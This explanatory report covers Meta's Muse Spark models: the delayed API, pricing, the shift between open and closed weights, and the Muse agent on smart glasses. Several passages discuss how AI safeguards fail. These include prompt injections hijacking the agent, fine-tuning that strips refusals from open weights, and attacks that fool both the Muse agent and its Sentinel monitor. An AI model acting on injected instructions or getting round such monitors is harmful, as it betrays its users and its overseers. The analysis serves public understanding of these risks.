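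The Journal also reported that, as of Tuesday 2 June, Meta still had no scheduled launch date. PYMNTS paraphrased this as "no plans to release the new model", which must be a mistake, because the same article describes Meta's plan to release the API in June.

### What Meta told Reuters

On the day of the Journal's report, a Meta spokesperson said the company was already testing the API with some early partners and looked forward to releasing it that month, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). The Journal's article included a similar statement from Meta that it planned a June release.

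Meta did not deny the earlier delays, the bugs or the missing infrastructure. Testing with partners was not new, since the private preview began in April. "No scheduled launch date" and "this month", the only statements that seem to conflict, can both be true if Meta was aiming for June but had not picked a day. The Journal itself had reported that the target was now June.

Meta had named only a month, and "looking forward to" expressed a hope rather than a promise. The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* nevertheless treated the statement as the first firm date. June passed without a public release, which fits the Journal's account of an unsettled schedule, although the delay beyond June was short.

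### The release on 9 July

Meta's two posts about the release have different dates. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), a guide for developers, is dated 8 July and says the model is available "today". Meta's main announcement is dated 9 July. Reuters (Varghese and Paul) and Quartz (2026) both put the release on Thursday, which was 9 July, so the later date is correct. Meta's staff may have prepared the guide a day early.

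The API arrived 90 days after Wang's post and nine days after the end of June. Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026) credited Meta with following through on a promise. That is fair to Wang, who had named no date, but Meta missed its June target.

Developers received Muse Spark 1.1 rather than the model Meta had announced in April. Varghese and Paul wrote that the new version was also expected to replace the Llama models on Meta's smart glasses. By then most of the glasses already had some version of Muse Spark, and only Meta Ray-Ban Display had yet to receive it. This suggests that version 1.1 was coming to the glasses, but does not establish when it arrived.

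Meta called the release a public preview and limited it to developers in the United States. Weiss noted that Meta gave no date for a full release. De Paola and colleagues describe the service as self-serve, but Quartz and *Meta Sparks A Price War* mention a waitlist. Perhaps developers had to wait for admission and could then create their own accounts and keys.

### What the Meta Model API offers

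Developers using the Meta Model API create a key that identifies their account, then send requests to Meta's servers. A request can include text, images, video and PDF files, and the model replies with up to 131,072 tokens of text. It can also search the web and cite what it finds, or call functions in the developer's software.

Meta's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A company whose software already works with one of those competitors can switch to Muse Spark, and back again just as easily, by changing the server address, key and model name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can also run on Muse Spark this way.

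The model can report where things are in a picture, which is its most interesting feature for a device with a camera. Meta's *Image understanding* gives the example of pointing to a power button and a water tank. The model returns a position for each on a grid from 0 to 1,000 in both directions, and the developer's software converts that into pixels. Glasses with a screen could use the position to draw a marker on the wearer's photo. Meta also recommends having the model point to every item before counting them, because this works much better on crowded pictures than asking only for a total.

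It is less clear whether a voice device could send speech directly. The text of *Models*, a page in Meta's API documentation, lists audio among the accepted inputs, but the page's table does not. A developer can avoid relying on audio input by converting speech to text first.

At launch, the API cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, and new accounts received $20 in free credit. Quartz reported that Mark Zuckerberg put this at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Park gets the same ratio in *Meta Enters the Paid API Market* by comparing Muse Spark's price with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Varghese and Paul point out that OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini cost less than Muse Spark. Whether Meta's price was low for a developer depends on which of these models could do the job.

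Meta kept the standard price for versions 1.2 and 1.3, but with version 1.2 it added a much cheaper "contributor" tier. Developers on this tier let Meta train future models on their requests and the model's replies, while Meta does not train on requests from the standard tier. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, which covers version 1.3, contributors pay $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. They can send 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier.

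Access widened over the following months. At first, according to Quartz, developers had to use Meta's own site because Meta was not yet offering the model through outside platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. OpenRouter soon listed the model, though its page for version 1.1, *Meta*, carried a notice restricting that version to users in the United States. By the time version 1.3 was out in September, Meta advertised "expanded global access" on its developer site, though it still called the service a public preview. Customers of the web hosting company Netlify can now use versions 1.1 to 1.3 without a key from Meta, according to Netlify's *Meta Models Now Available in AI Gateway*.

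### What 1,000 questions about a photo would cost

The published prices allow an estimate of what a developer would pay for the kind of question people ask their glasses. The estimate assumes 1,000 questions, each with one photo about 1,280 pixels across. Meta puts such a photo at 1,300 to 1,500 input tokens. Using 1,400 for the photo, 110 for the formatting that accompanies every request and 10 for the question gives 1,520 input tokens per question. Each spoken answer is assumed to take 40 output tokens, or roughly 30 words.

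The estimate also assumes that every question starts a new conversation, no question has to be resent after a failure, and the free credit has run out. It leaves out web searches and any standing instructions from the developer.

The remaining assumption is how many tokens the model uses for reasoning, which Meta bills as output even though the wearer never hears it. Developers can set the effort level, but Meta does not publish how many tokens each level uses on a photo, so the three amounts in the table are invented.

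| Reasoning tokens per question | Input cost | Output cost | Total, standard tier | Total, contributor tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.90 | $0.17 | $2.07 | $0.16 |
| 400 | $1.90 | $1.87 | $3.77 | $0.24 |
| 2,000 | $1.90 | $8.67 | $10.57 | $0.56 |

Without reasoning, the photo accounts for most of the bill. When the model uses 2,000 reasoning tokens, they cost more than four times as much as everything else combined. Uncertainty about the photo's size changes the standard totals by only about 13 cents.

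A real product would have some extra costs. For 1,000 questions, web search would add $2.50 if each question needs one search, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads. Sending 1,000 tokens of standing instructions with each question would add $1.25, or about $0.15 at the lower rate that eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* lists for tokens Meta's servers can reuse from earlier requests. Transcribing the questions with Meta's separate transcription model, which costs $0.18 an hour, would add about $0.25 if each question lasts five seconds.

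Someone who asks 20 such questions a day would cost the developer between $1.24 and $6.34 a month at the standard rate. An app with a subscription can afford that, but it is harder to cover for a company that sells a pair of glasses once and then pays for answers for years.

### Why Meta's own products came first

Running a model for one's own assistant is much easier than selling access to outside developers. Meta writes the instructions that Muse Spark receives on the glasses, chooses how much it reasons and decides which tools it can use. Meta can release the model to a few wearers at a time and stop if something breaks. If the model formats a reply in an unexpected way, Meta's engineers can fix the model or the software that reads the reply.

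With an API, other companies write the software that uses the model, and a small change in format can break products that Meta has never seen. Meta also has to count every token correctly, including those in the hidden reasoning, because it bills for them. Some customers will send a handful of requests, others thousands a minute. *Rate limits*, a page for Meta's earlier Llama API, explains that Meta caps each account's use to keep the service stable for everyone.

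Safety is also harder because a developer can replace Meta's instructions and connect the model to email, a web browser or a company's files. This exposes it to prompt injections, which worked far more often on the April model than on version 1.1.

These differences make the Journal's explanation believable, but they do not fully excuse the delay. 董 points out in *Meta最新AI模型API发布再度跳票，已推迟近两个月仍无上线日期*, a Chinese-language account of the Journal's report, that AI companies normally release an API with a new model or within weeks of it. Meta had also run a preview of an API for Llama, with keys and usage limits. However, Quartz reports that Meta had never before charged businesses to use a model.

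Meta may also have waited because developers wanted to use Muse Spark in agents, and the April version was weak at coding and long tasks. Wang told Axios that both were priorities for version 1.1. If Meta had sold access to the older model, developers would have immediately compared it with Claude and GPT on the work it did worst. However, the Journal's sources mentioned bugs and infrastructure, not a plan to wait for a better model.

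### What the delay meant for outside testing

For three months, most developers could not check Meta's scores for themselves. 董 writes that only a few evaluators with special permission had tested the model before its release.

Everyone else had to use the chat. In *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*, Willison (2026) describes trying the model on the day of the announcement through Meta's website, which required a Facebook or Instagram login. Using the chat gives a good impression of the product, but it is a poor way to test the model because the chat adds Meta's own instructions and tools, and a tester cannot easily send it thousands of questions under identical conditions.

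The API solved this for version 1.1 and its successors. Results soon appeared on outside leaderboards, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that version 1.1 came first on two tests of tool use, MCP Atlas and JobBench. Scale AI, in which Meta holds a 49% stake, runs MCP Atlas, so that test is less independent than it looks.

Meta's list of models for developers begins with version 1.1 and does not include the original Muse Spark. The model that reached the first glasses in May therefore seems never to have been available for public testing through the API. Since July, anyone with access could have sent the same photos to version 1.1 and to a downloaded copy of Llama 4 Maverick. By the estimate above, Muse Spark's answers to 1,000 questions would cost about as much as lunch. The results would apply only to the models, not to the glasses, where Meta controls the photo, the instructions and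 the amount of reasoning.

### Revenue and other companies' devices

Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mainly to build AI infrastructure, and investors wanted to know how it would earn the money back. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold access to their models. According to 董, Zuckerberg had said that businesses asked Meta for an API every week and that Meta was also considering selling spare computing capacity. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) likewise presents the paid API as part of Meta's search for income from AI.

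The lost sales were probably small next to that spending. At $2.07 per thousand, Meta would have to answer about 480 billion questions about photos to take in $1 billion. Coding agents use far more tokens per task, which is why Shay Boloor, an analyst at Futurum Equities, told Reuters that the API could give Meta a clearer path to revenue if the model competed with Claude and Codex on coding. The three months without an API to sell mattered more than the lost sales because developers were choosing tools and building around them during that time.

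The Next Web wrote that "a model without an API is a demo, not a platform". That was true for outside developers but an exaggeration for Meta, since Muse Spark was already answering the public's questions in Meta's own app.

Makers of competing glasses could not offer Muse Spark during the delay, but they could run Llama 4 themselves or use another company's model, as VisionClaw does. After 9 July, an American company could add Muse Spark too. On the standard tier, the later limit of 3,000 requests a minute would support about 144,000 wearers each asking 20 questions spread evenly over a 16-hour day. Real questions come in bursts, so the limit would support fewer wearers in practice.

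Such a company would rely on a direct competitor for the most important part of its assistant. Meta sets the price, can change the model and receives every photo that accompanies a question. The contributor tier would cut the bill by more than 90%, but it would also let Meta train on pictures taken by the manufacturer's customers, including pictures of people who never agreed to be photographed. To avoid this dependence, a manufacturer needed weights it could run on its own servers, which Meta later offered in a separate model, Muse Spark Open.

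## From open Llama weights to a closed model, and Muse Spark Open

Anyone could download Llama's weights for free, modify them and run them on their own equipment instead of Meta's servers, but Meta stopped offering this with Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A museum could fine-tune Llama 4 on its catalogue and run it on its own server to answer visitors' questions without sending anything to Meta. It could also keep the same version for as long as it liked.

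### The Llama licence and the term "open source"

The Llama 4 Community License required companies to get separate permission from Meta if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out, a limit that affected only a handful of very large companies. Products built on the model had to display "Built with Llama", and an acceptable use policy banned uses such as developing weapons. The policy also barred companies based in the European Union from using Llama 4's multimodal models, although people there could use products that others had built with them.

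Many programmers refuse to call this open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition, requires a licence not to discriminate against any group of people or any field of work. The 700-million limit conflicts with the first requirement, and the list of banned uses conflicts with the second.

Another objection is that the training data is missing. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, which excludes Llama. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the OSI asks for. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that a fuller release is possible by publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model.

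In the dispute over Llama 4's scores, people could test the downloadable Maverick themselves, but without the training data they could not check whether Meta had trained it on benchmark questions.

### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights and wrote that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Mark Zuckerberg said more definitely on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither statement gave a date. *Life After Llama* called the move to a closed model a significant loss for the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

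Zuckerberg had prepared for this in July 2025. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to share leading open models, but it would decide case by case.

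Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in October 2026 that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). Kitson contrasts this with a podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta was by then doing the same with its own best model, Muse Wonder.

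Critics suspect that money mattered more than safety. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* describes the closed models as an apparent attempt to chase OpenAI and Anthropic. It says Meta partly returned to open weights because running AI is getting more expensive and businesses want to control their own models. The blog Intelligibberish calls the April decision a betrayal and a broken promise, but that goes too far, because Zuckerberg had already said Meta would not release everything.

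The commercial explanation is persuasive because Meta's business changed. In a 2024 essay defending open models, Zuckerberg argued that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. In July 2026 it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. If Meta had published that model's weights under permissive terms, any hosting company could have sold access to the same model for less. The safety explanation also has some support, since Meta had rated Muse Spark as a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Both are reasons to keep the weights closed, and the public evidence does not show which one was decisive.

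### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta released its first open-weight Muse model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. According to Hugging Face (2026), the main site for downloading models, it has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model for agents that run on a person's own computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Wang said at the time that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow.

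They followed on 15 October, in a modified form called Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Release | Weights | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Use through Meta's products |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0, few restrictions |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Use through Meta's services |
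| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | Separate licence above a revenue limit |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has about twice as many parameters as Maverick and uses about two and a half times as many per token, which increases the computation per token by about the same factor. Meta called the first Muse Spark small. If that model was as large as Muse Spark Open, it was small only compared with what Meta planned to build next.

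PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, describes the open model as the August version with additional safety training, built on the same base model as version 1.3. Some observers had thought it was version 1.3, damaged by the safety training. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considers a safety-tuned 1.2 much more likely, because the open model scores only one point below version 1.2 on Artificial Analysis's index.

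PyTorch emphasizes coding and long tasks, but the model also accepts images and sound. A voice device could therefore send it a spoken question directly.

### What it takes to run the model

Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with M5 Ultra chips. Each has up to 512 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,024. As with Llama 4, all the parameters have to be in memory. Meta publishes the weights at two bytes per parameter, so in that format the weights alone need about 1,630 gigabytes and do not fit.

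The desktop version must therefore be compressed. The weights take 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves some memory for the conversation. At half a byte they take 408 gigabytes, though storing parameters less precisely can make answers worse.

Memory speed then limits how fast the model can answer. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes a second. At one byte per parameter, each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes, so if the two computers take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. A 40-token spoken answer would take about 1.4 seconds, plus the time to process the photo. If the model first wrote 400 tokens of reasoning, the wait would be about 15 seconds.

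Owen (2026), in *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers*, recommends that most people rent the model from a hosting company and use Muse Glimmer on a laptop. Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on the first day. Their ability to run a model that few people could run at home weakens Zuckerberg's 2025 argument that very large models are of little use to outsiders.

### Did Meta keep its word?

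Meta largely fulfilled its hope of publishing the weights of a later version. It released Muse Spark Open 190 days after expressing that hope, and the model was strong and only a few months old.

But Muse Spark Open is not strictly open source, and its licence is in one respect tighter than Llama's. By Lambert's reading, a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Llama's threshold is 700 million users, which far fewer companies exceed. A start-up could use the model for its own smart glasses for free, but a large electronics company would have to negotiate with Meta, a direct competitor.

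The licence also requires products to display "Built with Muse" and includes an acceptable use policy. The licence terms extend to the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may use those outputs to train other models. Lambert expects that many people will ignore the terms and that Meta will pursue only the worst violations, but he still considers the licence the most likely obstacle to the model's adoption.

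The licence also casts doubt on a motive raised in Kitson's article, qualifying for an exemption under the European Union's AI Act. The Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, provided they do not pose a systemic risk. The licence has a revenue limit and bans some uses, so it fits that exemption poorly. Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache licence, fits it better.

### The strongest American open model, for a time

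In October, Muse Spark Open was the most capable open-weight model from the United States, as Meta claimed. Lambert, who had no part in the release, called it the strongest "by quite some margin". He ranked it above the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had been out for two and three months respectively. *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Meta's broader claim that the model rivals leading Chinese ones and sometimes beats them, which is consistent with Lambert's ranking if Meta was referring to individual tests.

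The American title mattered because few models competed for it. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model the American company Reflection announced the same week. Western models also tend to attract many more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality. Wang wanted the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States, though he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open too.

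Seven weeks later, the claim probably no longer held. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match the earlier scores of the best closed ones. Its chart for 3 December puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The caption singles out Ergo, an American model, without mentioning Muse Spark Open, which suggests Ergo had overtaken it.

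### Safeguards that other people can remove

Before the release, Meta tested Muse Spark Open under its own framework for catastrophic risks and concluded that the model met the thresholds. Meta reported strong safeguards in every category it measured, published results with the model, and promised a full evaluation report later.

Safeguards are harder to maintain in an open model. When a model runs on Meta's own servers, the company can check requests and replies with separate programs, watch for repeated attacks and close accounts. None of these protections come with downloaded weights, so the model has to refuse harmful requests by itself. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. It also advises developers to add their own protections, though an attacker will not do so.

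An attacker can also train the refusals away. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to one of Meta's earlier open models with a single graphics chip and less than $200. Muse Spark Open is more than ten times larger, so the same attack would cost more, and its additional training may make it more resistant. But PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning the model on the day of its release, and an attacker could use the same tools to remove its refusals that a hospital would use to adapt it to its records. Meta's announcement does not mention testing how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning, which matters more for an open model than its refusal rate at release.

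Meta cannot recall the model if such a weakness appears. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models, already hosts a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, and other copies are on private disks. Meta can fix a jailbreak for everyone at once in the model it serves, but a fix for Muse Spark Open protects only the people who choose to install it.

The best reply is that withholding this model would have prevented little, because people could already download stronger Chinese ones. Mozilla estimates that open models match the closed leaders on long tasks after about four and a half months, so the protection from keeping a model closed is mostly temporary. This argument is a good defence of Muse Spark Open, but it is weaker for a model ahead of every other open one, since a few months can be enough to fix software flaws that the model would help attackers find.

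Open weights also make safety research easier, because researchers can examine and alter the calculations inside a model rather than only read what it writes through an API. That could help with evaluation awareness, since researchers can look inside the network for suspicions of being tested that the model does not write down. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or retire a model it offers through an API.

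Independence is the other main benefit. Developers who dislike Meta's prices can move Muse Spark Open to another host, and those who handle private photos can keep them on site. Developers who had built on Llama kept their models when Meta switched to a closed model, and Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site. Meta cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, which protects these users as well as attackers.

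### What this changes for a wearer

Meta decides which model the glasses use, whether or not its weights are open. Wearers could not keep Llama 4 when Muse Spark replaced it in May 2026, and they cannot choose Muse Spark Open now.

Closed weights mainly make the assistant harder to check. While the glasses ran Llama 4, researchers could download a closely related model and test it on street photos. They can now test Muse Spark Open, but the results only roughly indicate how the glasses' assistant behaves, because Meta gave the open model different safety training and has not said which version of Muse Spark the glasses use.

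Central control has advantages for wearers too. If someone discovers that a certain printed sign makes the assistant give false directions, Meta can correct the model for every pair of glasses overnight. But Meta can also change the model without telling anyone. A blind wearer who has learned that the assistant often misreads prices but seldom misreads bus numbers may find that this is no longer true after an update.

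Open weights offer technically skilled owners a way around Meta AI. Software like VisionClaw could send the camera and microphone feeds to a computer at home instead of to Google. Muse Glimmer would suit this better than Muse Spark Open, since it accepts images and its weights need only about 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. The wearer would lose "Hey Meta" but could decide which model answers and who stores the photos. People in those photos would have less protection, because Meta can make its own assistant refuse to identify a stranger but cannot enforce that refusal on a modified copy of a model in someone's home.

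## The Muse agent and the models that followed on the glasses

By the end of July 2026, Meta had named Muse Spark as the model behind Meta AI on every line of glasses it sold. In September it launched more glasses and a second assistant, the Muse agent, which it plans to bring to the glasses. Newer models followed in October and November. As a result, it is harder in December than it was in the summer to tell which model answers "Hey Meta".

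### The model on each line of glasses

| Glasses | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta | Muse Spark | Meta's May and June announcements, for the US and Canada, and its June release notes |
| Meta Glasses | Muse Spark | Meta's launch post of 23 June |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Muse Spark | Meta's July announcement, for the US |
| Models launched in September | Probably Muse Spark | Inference from the other lines |

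All the glasses in the United States therefore probably use Muse Spark. Meta has not said which version they use, and there were four by September. The July post about the Display uses the plural, "our Muse Spark models", so Meta may be running more than one.

The September glasses include new versions of Ray-Ban Meta and the Adventurer, and Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera. The Audio glasses weigh 43 grams, according to *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026). Meta would gain little by keeping an older AI model running just for these frames.

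### What the Muse agent does

Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States on 8 September, for people aged 18 and over. Users can write to it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp, and can give it a name and an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Basic use is free, and Meta sells subscriptions to people who want more. Like the glasses, the agent runs on Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse* links to version 1.3 for the agent, but the company has not disclosed which version the glasses use.

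A chatbot can draft an email, while an agent chooses the steps to reach a goal its user sets. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what its user would want to say and send the reply.

Each agent has its own virtual machine, a walled-off part of Meta's cloud that works like a separate computer. The machine has a web browser, stored files and a command line, and the agent can use it to write and run code, split work among subagents and schedule jobs, according to Heaney (2026), in *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent*. The agent can also make phone calls, and it keeps working when the user closes the app.

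According to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), some early users posted that the agent had cancelled forgotten subscriptions or negotiated a cheaper internet bill, and others had it return products or deal with parking tickets. These posts show that the agent can do such things, but not how often it fails, since few people post about failed attempts.

On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the Muse agent (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). That is a lot for six weeks, but some of those people may have used the agent only once. Shopping was the most popular use, with an average purchase of more than $200, according to *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese report on Meta's results. In the first week, people bought so much through the agent that Meta had to ask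 the payment company Stripe for a higher credit limit.

Zuckerberg wants Meta to earn a fee on these purchases, which merchants would probably pay. If the fee were 1%, a $200 purchase would bring in $2, about what Meta charges API customers for 1,000 photo questions answered without reasoning. A few purchases could pay for a wearer's ordinary questions for months. But the fee would give Meta a reason to steer people towards merchants that pay it, and someone who hears a single spoken recommendation cannot tell which options the agent left out.

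The agent reached Canada in September and the United Kingdom in November. It began appearing in the European Union on 7 December, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026).

### When the agent reaches the glasses

Meta said in its launch announcement that the agent was "coming soon to AI glasses". At Connect on 23 September, the official timing was "in the coming months", but Zuckerberg said "in the coming weeks" on stage and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said "soon", as Heaney noted. After the October earnings call, 字母榜 reported that the release was planned for November.

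The agent had not reached the glasses in the European Union by 7 December. The news site Techmeme's summary of *Meet Muse* (2026), Meta's European launch post, again gives the agent's arrival on the glasses as "in the coming months". It is less clear whether Meta met the November date in the United States, because the European schedule could be later.

Wearers will start the agent by saying "Hey Muse" or the name they have given it. It will work in the background and report back when it has finished. Meta's examples include booking appointments, finding replacement parts, logging meals and buying something the wearer is looking at. The Audio glasses could book appointments but, because they have no camera, could not buy something the wearer is looking at.

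Meta also seems to have considered replacing Meta AI with the agent. Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, found a setup screen with the prompt "Enable Impacc as your glasses assistant?" Siddiqui (2026) writes in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* that Impacc is probably Meta's internal name for the agent. The screen describes a beta version that lets wearers switch back to Meta AI at any time. It lists Live AI, navigation, Shazam's song recognition, and connections to the fitness services Strava and Health Connect as missing from the beta.

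Siddiqui reads the list as a preview of features to come. Anyone who switched to that beta would have to give up those features. For example, the agent could book a flight but could not give directions. The screen is evidence that Meta tested the feature, which it may since have changed or dropped. If Meta releases the option, wearers will be able to choose between two assistants for the first time, though both may run on the same model.

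### Booking a flight on a run

*Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026), an Engadget article, illustrates the plan with a jogger who has the assistant book a flight. Suppose the jogger wants to fly to San José on Friday. As an assistant that answers questions, Meta AI would read out some flight times and prices. If it picked San Jose in California when the jogger meant the one in Costa Rica, the jogger would probably notice from the flight times and ask again. If the Muse agent made the same mistake and bought the ticket, the mistake could cost the jogger hundreds of dollars.

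To book the flight, the agent needs access to accounts, a way to pay, some information about the jogger and permission to go ahead. The safeguards in the table come from Meta's launch announcement, which covers the agent on phones and the web.

| What the agent needs | Safeguards Meta describes | Open question on the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, such as an airline login | The user chooses which services to connect and what the agent may do in each. The agent can use stored passwords but not read them. | What happens if the airline asks for a code in the middle of the run? |
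| Payment | Stripe's Link service creates a card number that works only once. Some purchases have return guarantees. | Do the guarantees cover a flight to the wrong city? |
| Memory, such as the home airport and preferred seat | The user can tell the agent to forget something and can opt out of having conversations used for training. Meta's ad systems do not receive the conversations. | Does the agent remember what the camera sees, including other people? |
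| Confirmation | The agent asks before it buys anything or sends an email, and keeps a record of everything it does. | How much does it read aloud, and how does it know the wearer said yes? |

Confirmation is the hardest of these without a screen. On a phone, the jogger could check the airport, date, price and baggage rules at a glance. A spoken summary of 60 words takes about 25 seconds, and the jogger has to remember the beginning until it ends. "Shall I book the 9:40 to San José for $312?" is short enough to follow, but it leaves out the country. The agent could send the details to the phone, but then the jogger would have to stop and take it out. Meta Ray-Ban Display has an advantage because it can show the booking.

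The approval also has to come from the wearer. During the failed sauce demonstration at Connect in 2025, one man's voice woke every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. That was only embarrassing, but it would be worse if a stranger's "yes" approved a purchase. Requiring a tap on the frame would prevent most such accidents.

Hiding passwords from the agent stops it from leaking them, but the agent could still misuse an account it is signed in to. A prompt injection on an airline's page could cause this, since even the later versions of Muse Spark do not resist such attacks perfectly.

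Meta's main defence is a second agent called Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine as the Muse agent but is kept separate from it. Sentinel must approve anything the Muse agent does before it reaches the internet, and asks the user when necessary. How much this helps depends on whether the same attacks fool both agents. Suppose one attack in 100 fools the Muse agent and Sentinel misses one bad action in 10. One attack in 1,000 succeeds if their mistakes are unrelated, but the rate stays at one in 100 if every attack that fools the Muse agent also fools Sentinel. Meta's launch announcement gives no success rates for either agent.

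Some critics think the agent has too much access, no matter how well Meta guards it. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, would not trust Meta with so much personal information, given its record. Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple device security, advised people not to install the agent because malware on their device could use it to take over their "digital life". Sentinel seems less useful against such an attack, since a hijacked app could send requests that appear to come from the user.

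Heaney points out that Meta can also look inside the virtual machine. For people who object, Meta promised a Confidential VM by the end of 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. This would address Jarrow's concern better than Wardle's.

The agent also depends on other companies allowing it to use their websites. Amazon blocked it from its site in September, telling users that "unauthorized AI" violates its conditions of use. A wearer who sees a lamp in a café and asks the agent to buy one may therefore get it from another shop, perhaps at a higher price, or not at all.

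### Muse Wonder, the November models and Muse Ember

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents it as a model for agents and emphasizes two abilities. "Active Memory" means carrying details about the user, such as a preference for aisle seats, between conversations and recalling them when they matter. "Active Focus" means pursuing a difficult goal by trying other approaches when one fails, while asking for clarification and checking in before important actions.

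Both would help with the jogger's flight, though persistence has risks. If a booking page freezes after a persistent agent presses "pay", the agent may try another site and buy a second ticket. It needs to recognize that the first payment might have gone through.

Meta said Muse Wonder would soon power parts of the Muse agent, starting with subscribers. The model is therefore most likely to reach the glasses through the agent, and wearers who don't subscribe may have to wait longer for it. Meta also planned to use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models for everyone who uses the agent.

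On 6 November, Meta gave specialized models to Meta AI and the Muse agent. This release is the most likely of the autumn releases to have changed what wearers hear, because Meta AI is the assistant on the glasses. But a new model in Meta AI may not reach every product at once. In the spring, the app got Muse Spark almost five weeks before the first glasses did.

Muse Ember, released on 9 November, is Meta's smallest model. It is meant for the routine parts of an agent's work, such as calling other software or extracting facts from a long document. Meta offers it to developers through the API, and *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) does not present it as a model for the glasses.

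Muse Ember would still suit the glasses in some ways. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it uses as many tokens for a photo as Muse Spark does, 1,000 short spoken answers about photos would cost about $0.17 without reasoning, compared with $2.07 for Muse Spark. In Meta's tests, Ember scored 80.6 on PerceptionBench, which measures how well a model sees fine detail, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 78.6 and GPT-6 Luna scored 62.8. The models could use tools in that test, which takes time, so the result may be worse when a wearer wants an answer within a few seconds.

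### Google's Gemini glasses

Google planned to bring its Gemini assistant to glasses from Warby Parker and Gentle Monster in the autumn of 2026. A year earlier, UploadVR's reviewer had found Llama 4 on the Display less advanced than Gemini 2.5.

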